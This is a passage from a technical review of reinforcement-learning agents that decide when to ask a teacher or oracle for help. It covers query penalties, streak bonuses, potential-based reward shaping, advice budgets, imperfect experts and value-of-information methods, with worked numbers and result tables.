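The agent asked for help almost constantly in Lunar Lander, probably because there was no penalty for asking, but a small penalty might not have changed this. If the network were equally unreliable in every state, constant asking would still be the best policy at any penalty below 61 per query. Without the bonus, that threshold would be 17.

A price is more useful when states differ. Suppose the network fails 5 per cent of the time in easy states and 63.6 per cent in hard ones, the two kinds are equally common and arrive at random, and the oracle is always right. The network's average failure rate is still 34.3 per cent, and the policy with the highest mean reward depends on the price:

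| | Ask everywhere | Ask only in hard states | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | below 2.5 | 2.5 to 32 | above 32 |
| With the bonus | below 14 | 14 to 108 | above 108 |

A designer might set the penalty for each question at 5, a tenth of the reward for a success. The controller would then ask only in hard states if there were no bonus, but the bonus would make it ask everywhere, because a failure in an easy state can break a streak. An answer is also worth more if the controller asks at neighbouring steps, which pushes it toward asking always or never.

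Too little training could also explain the constant asking. Lunar Lander has 5⁶ = 15,625 states, but 40 epochs of 200 steps make only 8,000 training steps, so at least 7,625 states were never visited. The controller can have properly compared asking with acting in only a fraction of the rest. If the table starts at zero, the first option to succeed in a state gets a positive value, and a greedy controller then keeps choosing it. If it also breaks ties in favour of asking, it would ask almost everywhere without having learned that asking is better.

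### A reward that depends on earlier steps

Q-learning normally assumes that the reward is Markovian, which *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines as depending only on the last state and action. The streak bonus breaks this assumption. The same successful choice in the same state earns 100 if the previous four steps succeeded and 50 otherwise, but the Q-table has only one entry for both cases. With a learning rate as high as 0.5, that entry changes sharply with the controller's recent results.

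The table can also credit the wrong choice. Suppose the controller asked for help in one state just after a failure, and on another visit to that state acted alone in the middle of a streak. Both choices succeeded, but acting earned 100 and asking earned 50, a difference due entirely to earlier steps.

The standard fix is to add just enough history to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of a reward for reaching a goal for the first time, which needs one extra bit to record whether the agent has reached it before. The streak bonus needs a counter of successes since the last failure, with five values: 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more. The table then has five times as many states.

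*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a way to learn from less experience. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the relevant history and determines the reward, and the agent learns Q-values for each pair of task state and machine state. After every step, the agent can work out what it would have earned from each machine state and update all the corresponding Q-values. For the streak bonus, one step would update five entries. Having five times as many states hardly matters in the automata tasks, where the controller has few visible states, but it would give Lunar Lander 78,125 states.

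In Strategy, the counter would also carry information about the black box. After the junction, a winning run soon reaches a count of 4 while a losing run stays at 0, so the two would no longer share most of their table entries. Updating all five entries at once would remove this benefit by copying the outcomes of losing runs into the entries for long streaks, so the slower method is better in Strategy.

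### Potential-based shaping

Even with a counter, the bonus can change which policy is best. This is a general risk of reward shaping, which means adding rewards that the task itself does not give. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 at each step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together earn 1. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever then earns more than reaching the goal. The slides also quote a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle drove in circles for the same reason.

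Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, and that any other added reward may change it unless the designer knows more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the set unchanged.

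The proof works because the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero if the task never ends, and if the task does end, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent does. Every Q-value in a state therefore changes by the same amount, so the difference in Q-value between asking and acting stays the same.

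*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the sequence of states visited so far. If the state includes the counter, a designer could base a potential on the streak. Suppose the potential is 50 when the counter is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. The controller then receives 45 when the counter reaches 4, loses 5 at each further success and loses 50 when the streak breaks. After discounting, these shaping rewards sum to exactly zero.

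Avraham and Mirsky's bonus instead adds 50 to the reward at every step of a long streak and never subtracts anything. To make it potential-based shaping, they would also have to give the controller about 205 whenever it broke a long streak, equal to the discounted value of the bonuses it forfeits by failing.

The theorem therefore does not cover the bonus, but the bonus can leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. In Lunar Lander, the teacher can prevent every failure, so when questions are free, the best policy is to succeed every time, with or without the bonus.

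### When more failures earn more

The best policy can change when a controller has to trade long streaks against fewer failures. Compare two controllers that each repeat a fixed pattern forever:

| Repeated pattern | Success rate | Mean reward with the bonus | Mean reward without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five successes, two failures | 71% | 42.8 | 35.6 |
| Four successes, one failure | 80% | 39.9 | 39.9 |

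The less reliable controller earns more because it completes one streak in every cycle, while the other always fails one step too early. It also has the higher discounted return with a discount factor of 0.9, at 455 compared with 419, counted from the start of a cycle. If very long streaks were followed by very long runs of failure, a controller that succeeded at only a little over 40 per cent of steps would have a higher mean reward than the one that succeeds at 80 per cent.

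The bonus can also distort when a controller asks, by rewarding it for bunching its questions together even when this prevents no failures. Suppose the controller may ask at half of its steps, the oracle is always right and the network alone succeeds half the time. The controller then succeeds at 75 per cent of steps however it spaces its questions. But it receives about 14.5 in bonuses per step if it alternates five questions with five unaided steps, compared with 9.4 if it asks at every other step.

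Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much damage an unsafe bonus can do. They trained agents to cross small grids through a single opening in a wall or a strip of lava. One bonus rewarded each move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, without penalizing moves away. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task, and nearly all their final test episodes contained loops. Agents whose bonus used the same distance as a potential ended with average success rates of 97 per cent in the wall task and 61 per cent in the lava task.

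The streak bonus is much less dangerous than theirs, because an agent that repeats a loop earns it only if the steps in the loop succeed, which is what Avraham and Mirsky want. It would be riskier in a task that ends when the agent finishes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses per step can favour longer attempts or delayed endings. A delivery robot that earned 100 for each step of a long streak might collect more reward by postponing the delivery. The shared-control tests ran for a set number of steps, so this problem did not arise.

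A potential does not guarantee faster learning either. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's straight-line potential did no better than no shaping, but one based on the shortest open path clearly helped. In the wall task, with a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned, although all 10 learned without shaping. Dai proved that such shaping can change the maximum expected cost of getting from one state to another, a measure of how hard a task is to learn, by at most a factor of two.

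### The case for the bonus

The bonus can make a controller more likely to accept a failure that leads to lasting success. In Strategy, it raises the value of the teacher's deliberate failure at the junction from about 450 to 745, and the advantage of asking over acting alone from about 201 to 349. A larger advantage might be easier to learn from few runs, although the bonus also makes the rewards more variable. But asking was already the better choice without the bonus, so Strategy does not show that the controller needed the bonus.

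The bonus does change the decision when success requires several failures first. Suppose a controller can stay on a route worth 419, where every fifth step fails, or accept some failures and then succeed forever. It should accept at most one failure without the bonus, but up to six with it. Over 200 steps, that means at most six failures instead of forty, so the bonus lowers the failure rate in this case.

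The bonus works by offsetting the low discount factor. Raising the factor to 0.99 would justify up to 21 failures without a bonus and without favouring streaks for their own sake, but it could also slow learning.

A designer who wants to keep the bonus can deduct it later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) proved that a bonus based on past and present steps leaves the best policies unchanged if each bonus is deducted once, later in the same episode, and scaled up to offset discounting. The paper's simplest method deducts everything at the last step. This would be unworkable in a 200-step episode at a discount of 0.9, where the first bonus of 50 would become a deduction of about 42 billion. The paper's more general method allows earlier deductions, and deducting each bonus five steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes first,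 would mean deductions of at most about 85.

### The experiment that is missing

Avraham and Mirsky tested the Q-learner only with the bonus on and the query price at zero, so their results can't show whether the bonus helped in Strategy or whether the missing price caused the constant asking in Lunar Lander. Separating the two effects would take four versions of each experiment, one for each combination of bonus on or off and price on or off. Strategy would need many more than five runs per version because its failure rates varied widely.

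Testing Lunar Lander with a penalty of 10 per request and no bonus would help show why the controller asks so often. Under those conditions, a controller that had learned the right values would ask only in states where the network fails at least 20 per cent of the time. If it still asked about 190 times in 200 steps, the barely trained Q-table would be the more likely cause. If it asked much less, but went back to asking almost everywhere when the experimenters restored the bonus, the cause would be the reward.

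## Spending a limited budget of advice during training

A query budget prevents the constant asking seen in Lunar Lander without anyone having to set a penalty for each question. But every question the learner asks leaves it with fewer for later. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in action advising, where the oracle is a teacher that names an action, the learner carries it out, and the teacher is gone once training ends. A good rule for spending the budget makes the learner improve quickly and then do well without the teacher.

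### Who decides when to use the advice

Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, let the learner decide. According to Amir, Kamar and colleagues, in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Clouse's learner compares its highest and lowest Q-values in the current state and asks if they differ by less than a threshold t:

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) < t

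A small difference between the actions' Q-values suggests that the learner does not know which action is better, so it can ask for help when the difference is below a threshold. In the three-choice lock from the first section, a low threshold works perfectly. The learner asks only where no win has yet changed its Q-values, and so makes exactly the six queries that a Q-learner needs. The rule works badly where all actions are equally good, because the difference stays near zero and the learner keeps asking however much it practises.

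Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the decision to the teacher, who could advise only a fixed number of times. They used the same difference but computed it from the teacher's own fully trained Q-values, which changes its meaning. A large difference now marks an important state, where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. They compared four rules:

- Early advising spends the whole budget on the first states the learner meets.
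- Importance advising waits for states where the difference reaches a threshold.
- Mistake correcting also requires the learner to announce its action, and the teacher steps in only if that action is wrong.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's forecast of what the learner will do.

In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Mistake correcting did better than importance advising, which usually did slightly better than early advising. When teacher and learner both used the richer of two descriptions of the game, early advising had no significant effect on learning speed. The best schedules for those learners spread the same 1,000 pieces over 20 to 100 games. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and learner and reported the best. This favours the other three rules over early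 advising, which has nothing to tune.

A learner cannot apply these rules itself, because it does not have the teacher's Q-values. In 2016, Amir and colleagues measured how much difference that makes, again in Pac-Man. After 200 games with a teacher who corrected mistakes in important states, learners averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. The other rules, which included early advising, Clouse's rule and two more under which the learner asked for advice, all beat having no advice but did not differ significantly from one another. To correct mistakes, however, the teacher had to watch 72,382 states, compared with 6,359 under the most demanding of the rules in which the learner asked.

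### Why asking early or at random is hard to beat

Early advising is a strong rule because a beginner gains from almost any correct action, and early experience shapes what the learner does next. When rewards are sparse, advice at many consecutive steps also helps. Suppose a lock needs 20 correct choices, each from three options, and the learner may ask 100 questions. If it asks at every step, it opens the lock five times. If it asks at a random half of the steps and guesses at the others, it chooses correctly two thirds of the time and opens the lock about once in 3,300 episodes. It will probably use up its questions in about ten episodes without opening the lock.

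Random advising spreads the budget over a longer period, so the learner can still ask for help when it reaches parts of the task that a beginner never sees. Between questions, the learner also finds out where its own choices lead. Neither rule needs an estimate of what the learner knows, so errors in such an estimate can't affect them.

### Asking where advice would be new

Ercument Ilhan, Jeremy Gow and Diego Perez-Liebana proposed a more selective rule in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*. Earlier rules for deep reinforcement learning made the learner ask in states that were unlike those it had trained on or where its Q-value estimates were uncertain. Novelty and uncertainty both fall as the learner trains, even if it is training badly. A learner that practises alone before the teacher arrives may therefore settle on a poor policy and not ask for advice, because its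 surroundings are familiar and its estimates are stable.

Ilhan and colleagues instead measure how new the advice would be. The learner has two extra neural networks with random initial weights. The network G never changes, and the network Ĝ learns to reproduce G's output. The novelty of state s is the remaining error:

n(s) = ‖Ĝ(s) − G(s)‖²

The learner asks with probability n(s)/η, capped at 1, where n(s) is the novelty of state s and η is a threshold set in advance. With η at 0.001, a novelty of 0.0005 gives a 50% chance of asking. After asking, the learner trains Ĝ on that state, which makes it less likely to ask there again. It trains Ĝ only when it asks, so practising without the teacher doesn't lower a state's novelty. Ĝ trains on one state at a time and loses accuracy on states it hasn't been trained on recently, so the learner occasionally asks about them again. Ilhan and colleagues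 consider this useful because carrying out an expert's action once doesn't guarantee that the learner has absorbed it.

Because the rule does not use rewards, it works from the first step of a task with sparse rewards, whereas a query policy that learns from rewards cannot start learning until it receives some. The drawback is that the learner asks about a new but harmless state as readily as about a new and dangerous one.

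Ilhan and colleagues tested the rule on deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network and train it on random samples from a memory of past steps. In their first task, GridWorld, the learner has 50 steps to cross a 9 × 9 grid. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Falling into a pit ends the episode, and a random action replaces one in ten of the learner's actions. The teacher always names the next step on the shortest path. Training lasted 100,000 steps, with a budget of 5,000 or 50,000 questions.

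With 5,000 questions, every rule did reasonably well except random advising, which was no better than having no teacher. In a second version, the teacher became available only after 25,000 steps. Learners that asked based on state novelty or uncertainty did not benefit from it, while those that asked based on advice novelty benefited with either budget. This result, the clearest in the study, shows a defect in the two older triggers more than a special strength of the new one, since a learner that asks at every step until its budget is gone would also use a late teacher.

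The second set of tests used MinAtar, simplified versions of five Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The teachers were deep Q-networks already trained on each game, and were available from the start. The learners trained for 1.5 million steps and could ask 50,000 or 250,000 questions, about 3 or 17 per cent of the steps. The table gives the average percentage difference from early advising across the five games. Learning speed is the area under the curve of scores during training.

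| | Final score, 50,000 questions | Final score, 250,000 | Learning speed, 50,000 | Learning speed, 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −35.0 | −33.0 | −42.4 | −29.9 |
| Random | +5.6 | +15.9 | +13.9 | +37.0 |
| Uncertainty | +9.7 | +12.1 | +17.0 | +40.1 |
| State novelty | +17.0 | +10.8 | +22.5 | +26.5 |
| Advice novelty | +20.3 | +17.1 | +23.3 | +31.4 |

Advice novelty had the best average final score with both budgets, but its lead is small. With 50,000 questions, its final score was significantly better than early advising's in two games, random advising's in one, and state novelty's in none. Breakout also strongly affects the averages, because early advising barely beat having no teacher there. Without Breakout, advice novelty's advantage over early advising falls from 20 to about 10 per cent, and random advising does about 4 per cent worse than early advising.

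The threshold η also needed tuning for each game, and the chosen values ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. Each trial run uses advice, so tuning η this way with a human teacher would take far more advice than the stated budget.

### When more advice slows learning

Raising the advice budget from 50,000 to 250,000 questions did not make the MinAtar learners faster. Under advice novelty, the larger budget reduced the area under the learning curve by 7 to 23 per cent across all five games. In Space Invaders, the area fell slightly below that of a learner with no teacher. Final scores changed less, and in two games they rose a little. In GridWorld, where 50,000 questions would cover half of training, performance collapsed for learners that asked early. Learners that used uncertainty or novelty to decide when to ask declined less because they left part of the budget unused.

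Asking for advice carried no penalty in these experiments beyond using up the budget, so the decline must come from the experience that advice replaces. At each advised step, the learner sees what follows the teacher's action, not what would have followed its own. If it overestimates a bad action, it can correct the mistake only by trying that action. Ilhan and colleagues similarly attribute the decline to a shortage of experience with the learner's own policy. They think this is also why random advising performs well with a large budget.

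A much simpler learner shows the same effect. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?*, a Q-learner played the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, a puzzle with 27 states that takes at least seven moves to solve. When an expert made every second move, the learner at first needed about ten moves per game instead of about a hundred. But the learner without help overtook it after 400 games and reached the shortest solution after 1,000, while the helped learner took 3,000. The expert kept steering the game toward the solution, so the helped learner rarely or never reached some states whose values it still had to learn.

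A teacher can give much less advice without slowing learning, at least in easy tasks. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Torrey and Taylor (2012) used a 20 × 20 maze from Clouse's thesis. Their teacher became less likely to advise in a state as the learner's experience there caught up with the teacher's. Learners with this teacher received about a hundredth as much advice as learners whose teacher advised at the same rate in every state, and did about as well. The maze has no critical decision points, so little of the extra advice could have mattered.

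Besides any penalty for asking, each question therefore takes away a chance for the learner to test its own policy. This loss grows as the policy improves and the teacher has less to add, so there is a best number of questions even when asking carries no penalty. In MinAtar, the best number for learning speed under advice novelty was below 250,000.

### Asking when the best value is low

As described in the first section, the other learner in the Tower of Hanoi study asks for help when its highest Q-value, which measures how promising the state is, is below a threshold. Clouse's rule is similar but uses the difference between Q-values, which measures how much the choice of action matters.

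The puzzle's rewards illustrate the problem. Reaching the goal earns 100, other legal moves earn nothing, and the discount is 0.8. The correct value of the best move is therefore 100 when the goal is one move away, 51 at four moves and 26 at seven, the greatest possible distance. With a threshold below 26, the learner stops asking in a state once it has learned the right value there. With a threshold of 50, it keeps asking forever in every state five or more moves from the goal, even if it knows the best move. Late rewards make this worse, because discounting lowers the value of early states most. In a task with several possible rewards, no single threshold can separate states the learner doesn't understand from states where little reward is available.

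Advice novelty avoids this mistake because a state's novelty does not depend on its distance from the reward. But neither rule estimates how much reward an answer would add, which value-of-information methods try to do.

### Asking when progress stalls

A learner can also judge its need for help by whether it is still improving. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called SPARQ on this idea. They combine a query price with a budget of B questions. The reward at step t is

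r_t + λf_t − cq_t

Here r_t is the task's own reward, f_t is the oracle's feedback, λ is the weight on that feedback, c is the penalty for each query, and q_t is 1 if the learner asks for help and 0 otherwise. The learner asks when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for P steps, provided it has queries left and a waiting period has passed since its last one. It then carries out the oracle's action.

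Muraleedharan and Anamika J H describe the goal as optimising the acting policy and the query policy together, but they fix the query rule by hand. They suggest setting P to one or two times the length of a typical episode and adjusting the waiting period until the learner asks at the desired rate. The reward includes a penalty for each query, but only the acting policy learns from that reward, so a higher penalty would not directly make the learner more selective. They also say the added terms follow the principles of potential-based shaping. A fixed penalty per query does not have that form, so the guarantee described in the previous section does not cover it.

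They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp, plus shaping based on the distance to the cube. All learners used soft actor-critic (SAC), a method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their Q-values. The comparison covered four ways of asking, each after 50,000 training steps. Return here is net of a price of 0.05 per question:

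| | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61% | 0% | 91.1 | 0 |
| Asks at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 | 0.63 |
| Always asks | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 | 1.33 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 | 0.66 |

SPARQ and random asking both matched constant asking with about half as many questions. Random asking used slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and earned a slightly higher return, but constant asking had the highest return. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, the extra questions in constant asking added only about 0.03 in penalties per success, too little to affect the comparison.

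Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute the success of random asking to the simplicity of the task. The task is very simple, since the learner observes the cube's two coordinates and only has to repeat them as the position for the arm to move to, which almost any correct example teaches. They still prefer SPARQ because it asks questions at a low and steady rate, which may be easier on a person. They also report that it learned faster and more steadily than random asking, but they have not yet repeated the experiment over several training runs. The spread they give for the unaided learner, 0.49 around a success rate of 0.61, is what about 100 separate attempts by a single trained policy would produce.

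Sparse rewards would be a harder test, because the robot's distance-based shaping gave it a sign of progress that many tasks lack. With sparse rewards, a learner's return stays at zero until its first success, so SPARQ asks for advice as soon as each waiting period ends, much like early advising with pauses. Return is also flat once the learner has mastered the task, so the rule cannot distinguish a learner that is stuck from one that has finished. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H acknowledge that some questions continue after learning is complete, and suggest an extra rule that stops them once the success rate is high enough.

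### Learning from an imperfect expert

The teachers so far were mostly good at their tasks, but an engineer who wants to improve an existing controller usually has a weaker teacher, such as a hand-tuned feedback rule. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared five ways of using such a teacher. All five were built on SAC, tuned by the same procedure, and trained for a million steps. Each result covers 100 training runs, or 50 for the running task.

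IBRL takes whichever action the critic values more, the expert's or the learner's, much like a learner that asks when Q(s, ask) exceeds Q(s, act). EDGE, which Berthelot and colleagues designed, turns the same comparison into probabilities, so either action can be chosen. It also lowers the value of actions on which several critics disagree. In JSRL with a curriculum, the expert begins each episode and hands over to the learner earlier as training progresses. In JSRL with a warm start, the expert acts for the first part of training and then stops, which amounts to early advising. Residual SAC always takes the expert's action and adds a limited correction.

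The four tasks were flying an aircraft in a circle, keeping liquid in connected tanks at set levels, controlling a glass furnace, and making a simulated cheetah run. Only the aircraft can end an episode early, by crashing. The table gives the typical return at the end of training:

| | Aircraft | Cheetah | Furnace | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| SAC without expert | −6,099 | 666.9 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
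| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| JSRL, curriculum | 9,291 | 817.5 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| JSRL, warm start | 9,651 | 773.5 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 738.8 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

The expert helped most with the aircraft, where the learner failed alone. The expert there was mediocre, but four of the five methods earned roughly twice its return, so a teacher can be worth consulting even when it is not nearly optimal. In the tanks and the furnace, where SAC did well alone, the expert added at most 3 per cent. Berthelot and colleagues conclude that no method beat the expert on these two tasks and that an engineer should simply use the expert. Their scores support this only for the tanks, and even there Residual SAC was slightly ahead. In the furnace, SAC alone beat the expert by 25 per cent.

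They also made the experts or the conditions worse by mistuning the experts' settings during training, adding a constant error to their actions after training, or adding random noise to the learner's observations after training. From all these results, they identified three ways the methods fail.

They call the first a critic blind spot, and it affects IBRL. Wherever the expert's action has the higher estimated value, IBRL carries out only that action, so the critic receives no new evidence about the learner's own choice. The actor is then trained on outdated estimates. This is a specific form of the problem of displaced experience. The final scores offer only thin evidence for it. In the tanks, IBRL did about 2 per cent worse than SAC without an expert (p = 0.031), but in the furnace it did no worse. Both versions of JSRL scored even lower in the tanks, although neither chooses actions this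 way. Shorter runs with the aircraft provide better evidence. A version of EDGE that always took the action with the higher value, without the penalty for disagreement, reached 2,293 after 300,000 steps. Restoring the element of chance raised this to 6,109.

Residual SAC fails when the expert is poor, because its correction is too small to undo the expert's mistakes. On the aircraft task, it ended up performing worse than the expert alone. The small correction helps when the expert is good, because residual SAC starts at the expert's level and cannot move far from it.

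The remaining failure affects JSRL with a warm start. A badly tuned expert fills the learner's memory with poor examples, and the learner cannot consult the expert later. In the aircraft task with a mistuned expert, JSRL's return fell to −6,590. EDGE did significantly better at −4,745, but this was still far below its usual 9,409. Early advising carries the same risk because it uses the whole budget before the learner can estimate how good the teacher is.

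Berthelot and colleagues turned these findings into a decision rule. It measures the expert's quality against the return that reinforcement learning reaches without it:

| Situation | Use | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at 90% or more, no early endings | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Expert at 60% or less, no early endings | IBRL or JSRL with a curriculum | Residual SAC |
| Failure can end an episode early | JSRL with a curriculum, or EDGE | Residual SAC |
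| Expert badly tuned during training | JSRL with a curriculum, or EDGE | JSRL with a warm start |
| Errors or noise after training | Residual SAC | |

The rule comes from the same four tasks that illustrate it and is offered as a guide for others to test. All four tasks give rewards at nearly every step, so the rule may not hold where success is rare. The learners that use an expert also receive its internal state (for example, a controller's running record of past errors) as an input, so none of them is fully independent of the expert even after training.

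The comparison doesn't limit or penalize consulting the expert, and doing either could change the rule. IBRL and EDGE need the expert's action at every training step, even when they reject it, and Residual SAC also needs it after training. JSRL with a curriculum, which is recommended in three of the five situations, stops using the expert's actions by the end of training. But if the point in each episode where the expert hands over to the learner moves earlier at a steady rate, the expert still acts in about half of the million training steps, which is twice as many queries as the larger MinAtar budget allows.

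## Estimating what an answer is worth before paying for it

Novelty, stalled progress and low Q-values are indirect signs that a learner needs help. A learner can instead estimate how much reward an answer would add, which decision theorists call the value of information, and ask only if that amount exceeds the penalty for asking. An answer adds reward only by changing the learner's later choices, so one that would change none has no value, however unsure the learner is.

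Suppose a learner will face the same choice m times. Write U(a) for the reward from option a, y for a possible answer and c for the query price. The net value of asking once, before the first choice, is

m × [ E_y max_a E(U(a) | y) − max_a E(U(a)) ] − c

The first term in the brackets is the expected reward if the learner receives an answer and picks the option that then looks best, averaged over the answers it might receive. The second is the expected reward of the option that looks best before asking.

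### Two options and an unreliable oracle

Suppose option A succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Option B succeeds either 90 or 20 per cent of the time, and the learner considers the two equally likely. B's average is 55 per cent, so without help the learner picks A. A reliable oracle can reveal B's actual success rate. If it is 90 per cent, the learner switches to B and gains 0.3 successes per use. Otherwise it stays with A and gains nothing. The answer is therefore worth 0.15 successes per use on average. If each query means giving up one success, asking is worthwhile for a learner that will choose a hundred times, but not for one that will choose only once.

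| How often the oracle is right | Successes gained per use | Uses needed to repay a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 13 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 55% | 0 | never |

If the oracle is less than about 57 per cent accurate, a single answer is worthless, because B still looks worse than A even if the oracle calls B good. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) lists the quality of the teacher's advice, along with its cost and the learner's uncertainty, among the things an estimate of an answer's value has to include.

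Several weak answers can be worth buying together even when one alone is not. Suppose the learner can consult two oracles that are each right 55 per cent of the time and make independent errors. If both call B good, B's expected success rate rises to about 62 per cent, and the learner should switch to it. Together, the two answers are worth about 4.9 successes over 1,000 uses, for a price of 2. A learner that uses a myopic calculation, valuing one answer at a time, values the first at zero and never asks. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, uses a myopic calculation to help an agent decide when to ask its human operator.

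### Paying to see a reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which David Krueger and colleagues first presented in 2016, the answer that the agent pays for is its own reward, which it earns whether or not it looks. The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, a set of K options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. The agent picks one arm in each of n rounds and tries to minimise its expected regret:

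E Σ ( μ* − R_t + c q_t )

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward in round t, and q_t is 1 if the agent pays to look and 0 otherwise.

The best strategy is to look at the reward in every round up to some point and then never again. An agent that skips looking enters the next round with the same information and one round fewer in which to use it, so looking can only have become less worthwhile. Deciding when to stop is hard. If rewards are 0 or 1, an exact solution has to cover every record of successes and failures the agent could accumulate, and with K arms and n rounds the number of records grows in proportion to n²ᴷ. Two arms and 10,000 rounds allow about 400 trillion records, and six arms over the same number of rounds allow about 2 × 10³⁹.

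The usual exploration methods do not help an agent decide when to ask for a reward. Optimistic methods plan as if uncertain rewards were high, and Thompson sampling plans as if one set of rewards drawn from the agent's beliefs were true. Because both plan as if the rewards were known, they give the agent no reason to ask to see them. Myopic value of information also fails, because seeing one more reward seldom changes which arm looks best.

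Krueger and colleagues therefore designed a rule that looks further ahead, the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates the number k of further looks in a row that would bring the second-best arm level with the best, and keeps paying while

c k < α × (expected regret from committing to the best-looking arm now)

where α is a setting that the designer tunes. Suppose eight looks at a price of 2 could change the agent's mind, and committing now would lose 0.02 per round on average. With α at 1, the agent keeps looking if 1,000 rounds remain, because the expected loss of 20 exceeds 16, and commits if 500 remain. In tests with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat its rivals, but it coped better with different prices. Two of the rivals ignored the price.

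In tasks with several states, some rewards are unavoidable and so cannot affect any decision, such as a reward for being in the starting position in chess. Krueger and colleagues built a Y-shaped task in which only the rewards in the last two states are worth looking at. Methods that separately estimated the value of seeing each reward did best there. In a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end, these methods earned more reward than methods that used simulation to choose a single number of looks to use in every state, but they looked so often that they did worse once the cost of looking was subtracted. Never looking also did remarkably well in the chain when that cost was high, which Krueger and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the task and the agent's overoptimistic starting beliefs.

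### Planning queries by tree search

In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) looked for a method that approaches the exact solution as computing time grows. They include the agent's beliefs in the state, so seeing a reward moves the agent to a new state from which it can earn more. Ordinary planning then accounts for the value of an answer without a separate formula. For a plain Q-learner without beliefs in its state, taking an action and querying its reward is always worth less than taking the same action without querying, by the query penalty c, so it learns never to query.

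The planner, BAMCP, repeatedly samples a possible task from the agent's beliefs and simulates a future in it. It stores the results in a tree that branches on actions and observations, and explores the more promising branches further. When a simulation goes past the end of the tree, a Q-learner trained on real experience chooses the simulated actions.

BAMCP almost never queried the reward, because of what Schulze and Evans call a vicious circle. The Q-learner improves only when the agent queries real rewards. The agent does that only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, which requires the simulated agent to use what it learned, and an untrained Q-learner doesn't. Their improved version, BAMCP++, trains the Q-learner inside each simulation, so that a simulated answer improves the simulated actions after it. It also averages several simulations before extending a branch, so it is less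 likely to reject a query after a few unlucky results.

The test of BAMCP and BAMCP++ used two arms that paid off 20 and 80 per cent of the time, a query price of 0.5 and 200,000 simulations. In runs longer than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ mostly came close to the return of an agent that always picks the better arm and pays for three queries, while BAMCP did little better than random choice. With exactly 15 rounds, BAMCP++ still wrongly preferred not to query after 100,000 simulations. In so short a run, a query is worth its price only if the agent then plays almost perfectly. Few simulated futures contain such play, so the planner itself runs into the problem of delayed rewards.

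Larger tasks gave mixed results. In Late Fork, the agent passes through a fixed series of states to a single choice at the end, so only the rewards at that choice are worth seeing. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and every later reward bears on it. First-N is a Q-learner that pays on its first N visits to each state and action. The table gives average total returns, with five-step forks and a maximum of 1 per episode in the fork tasks:

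| | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

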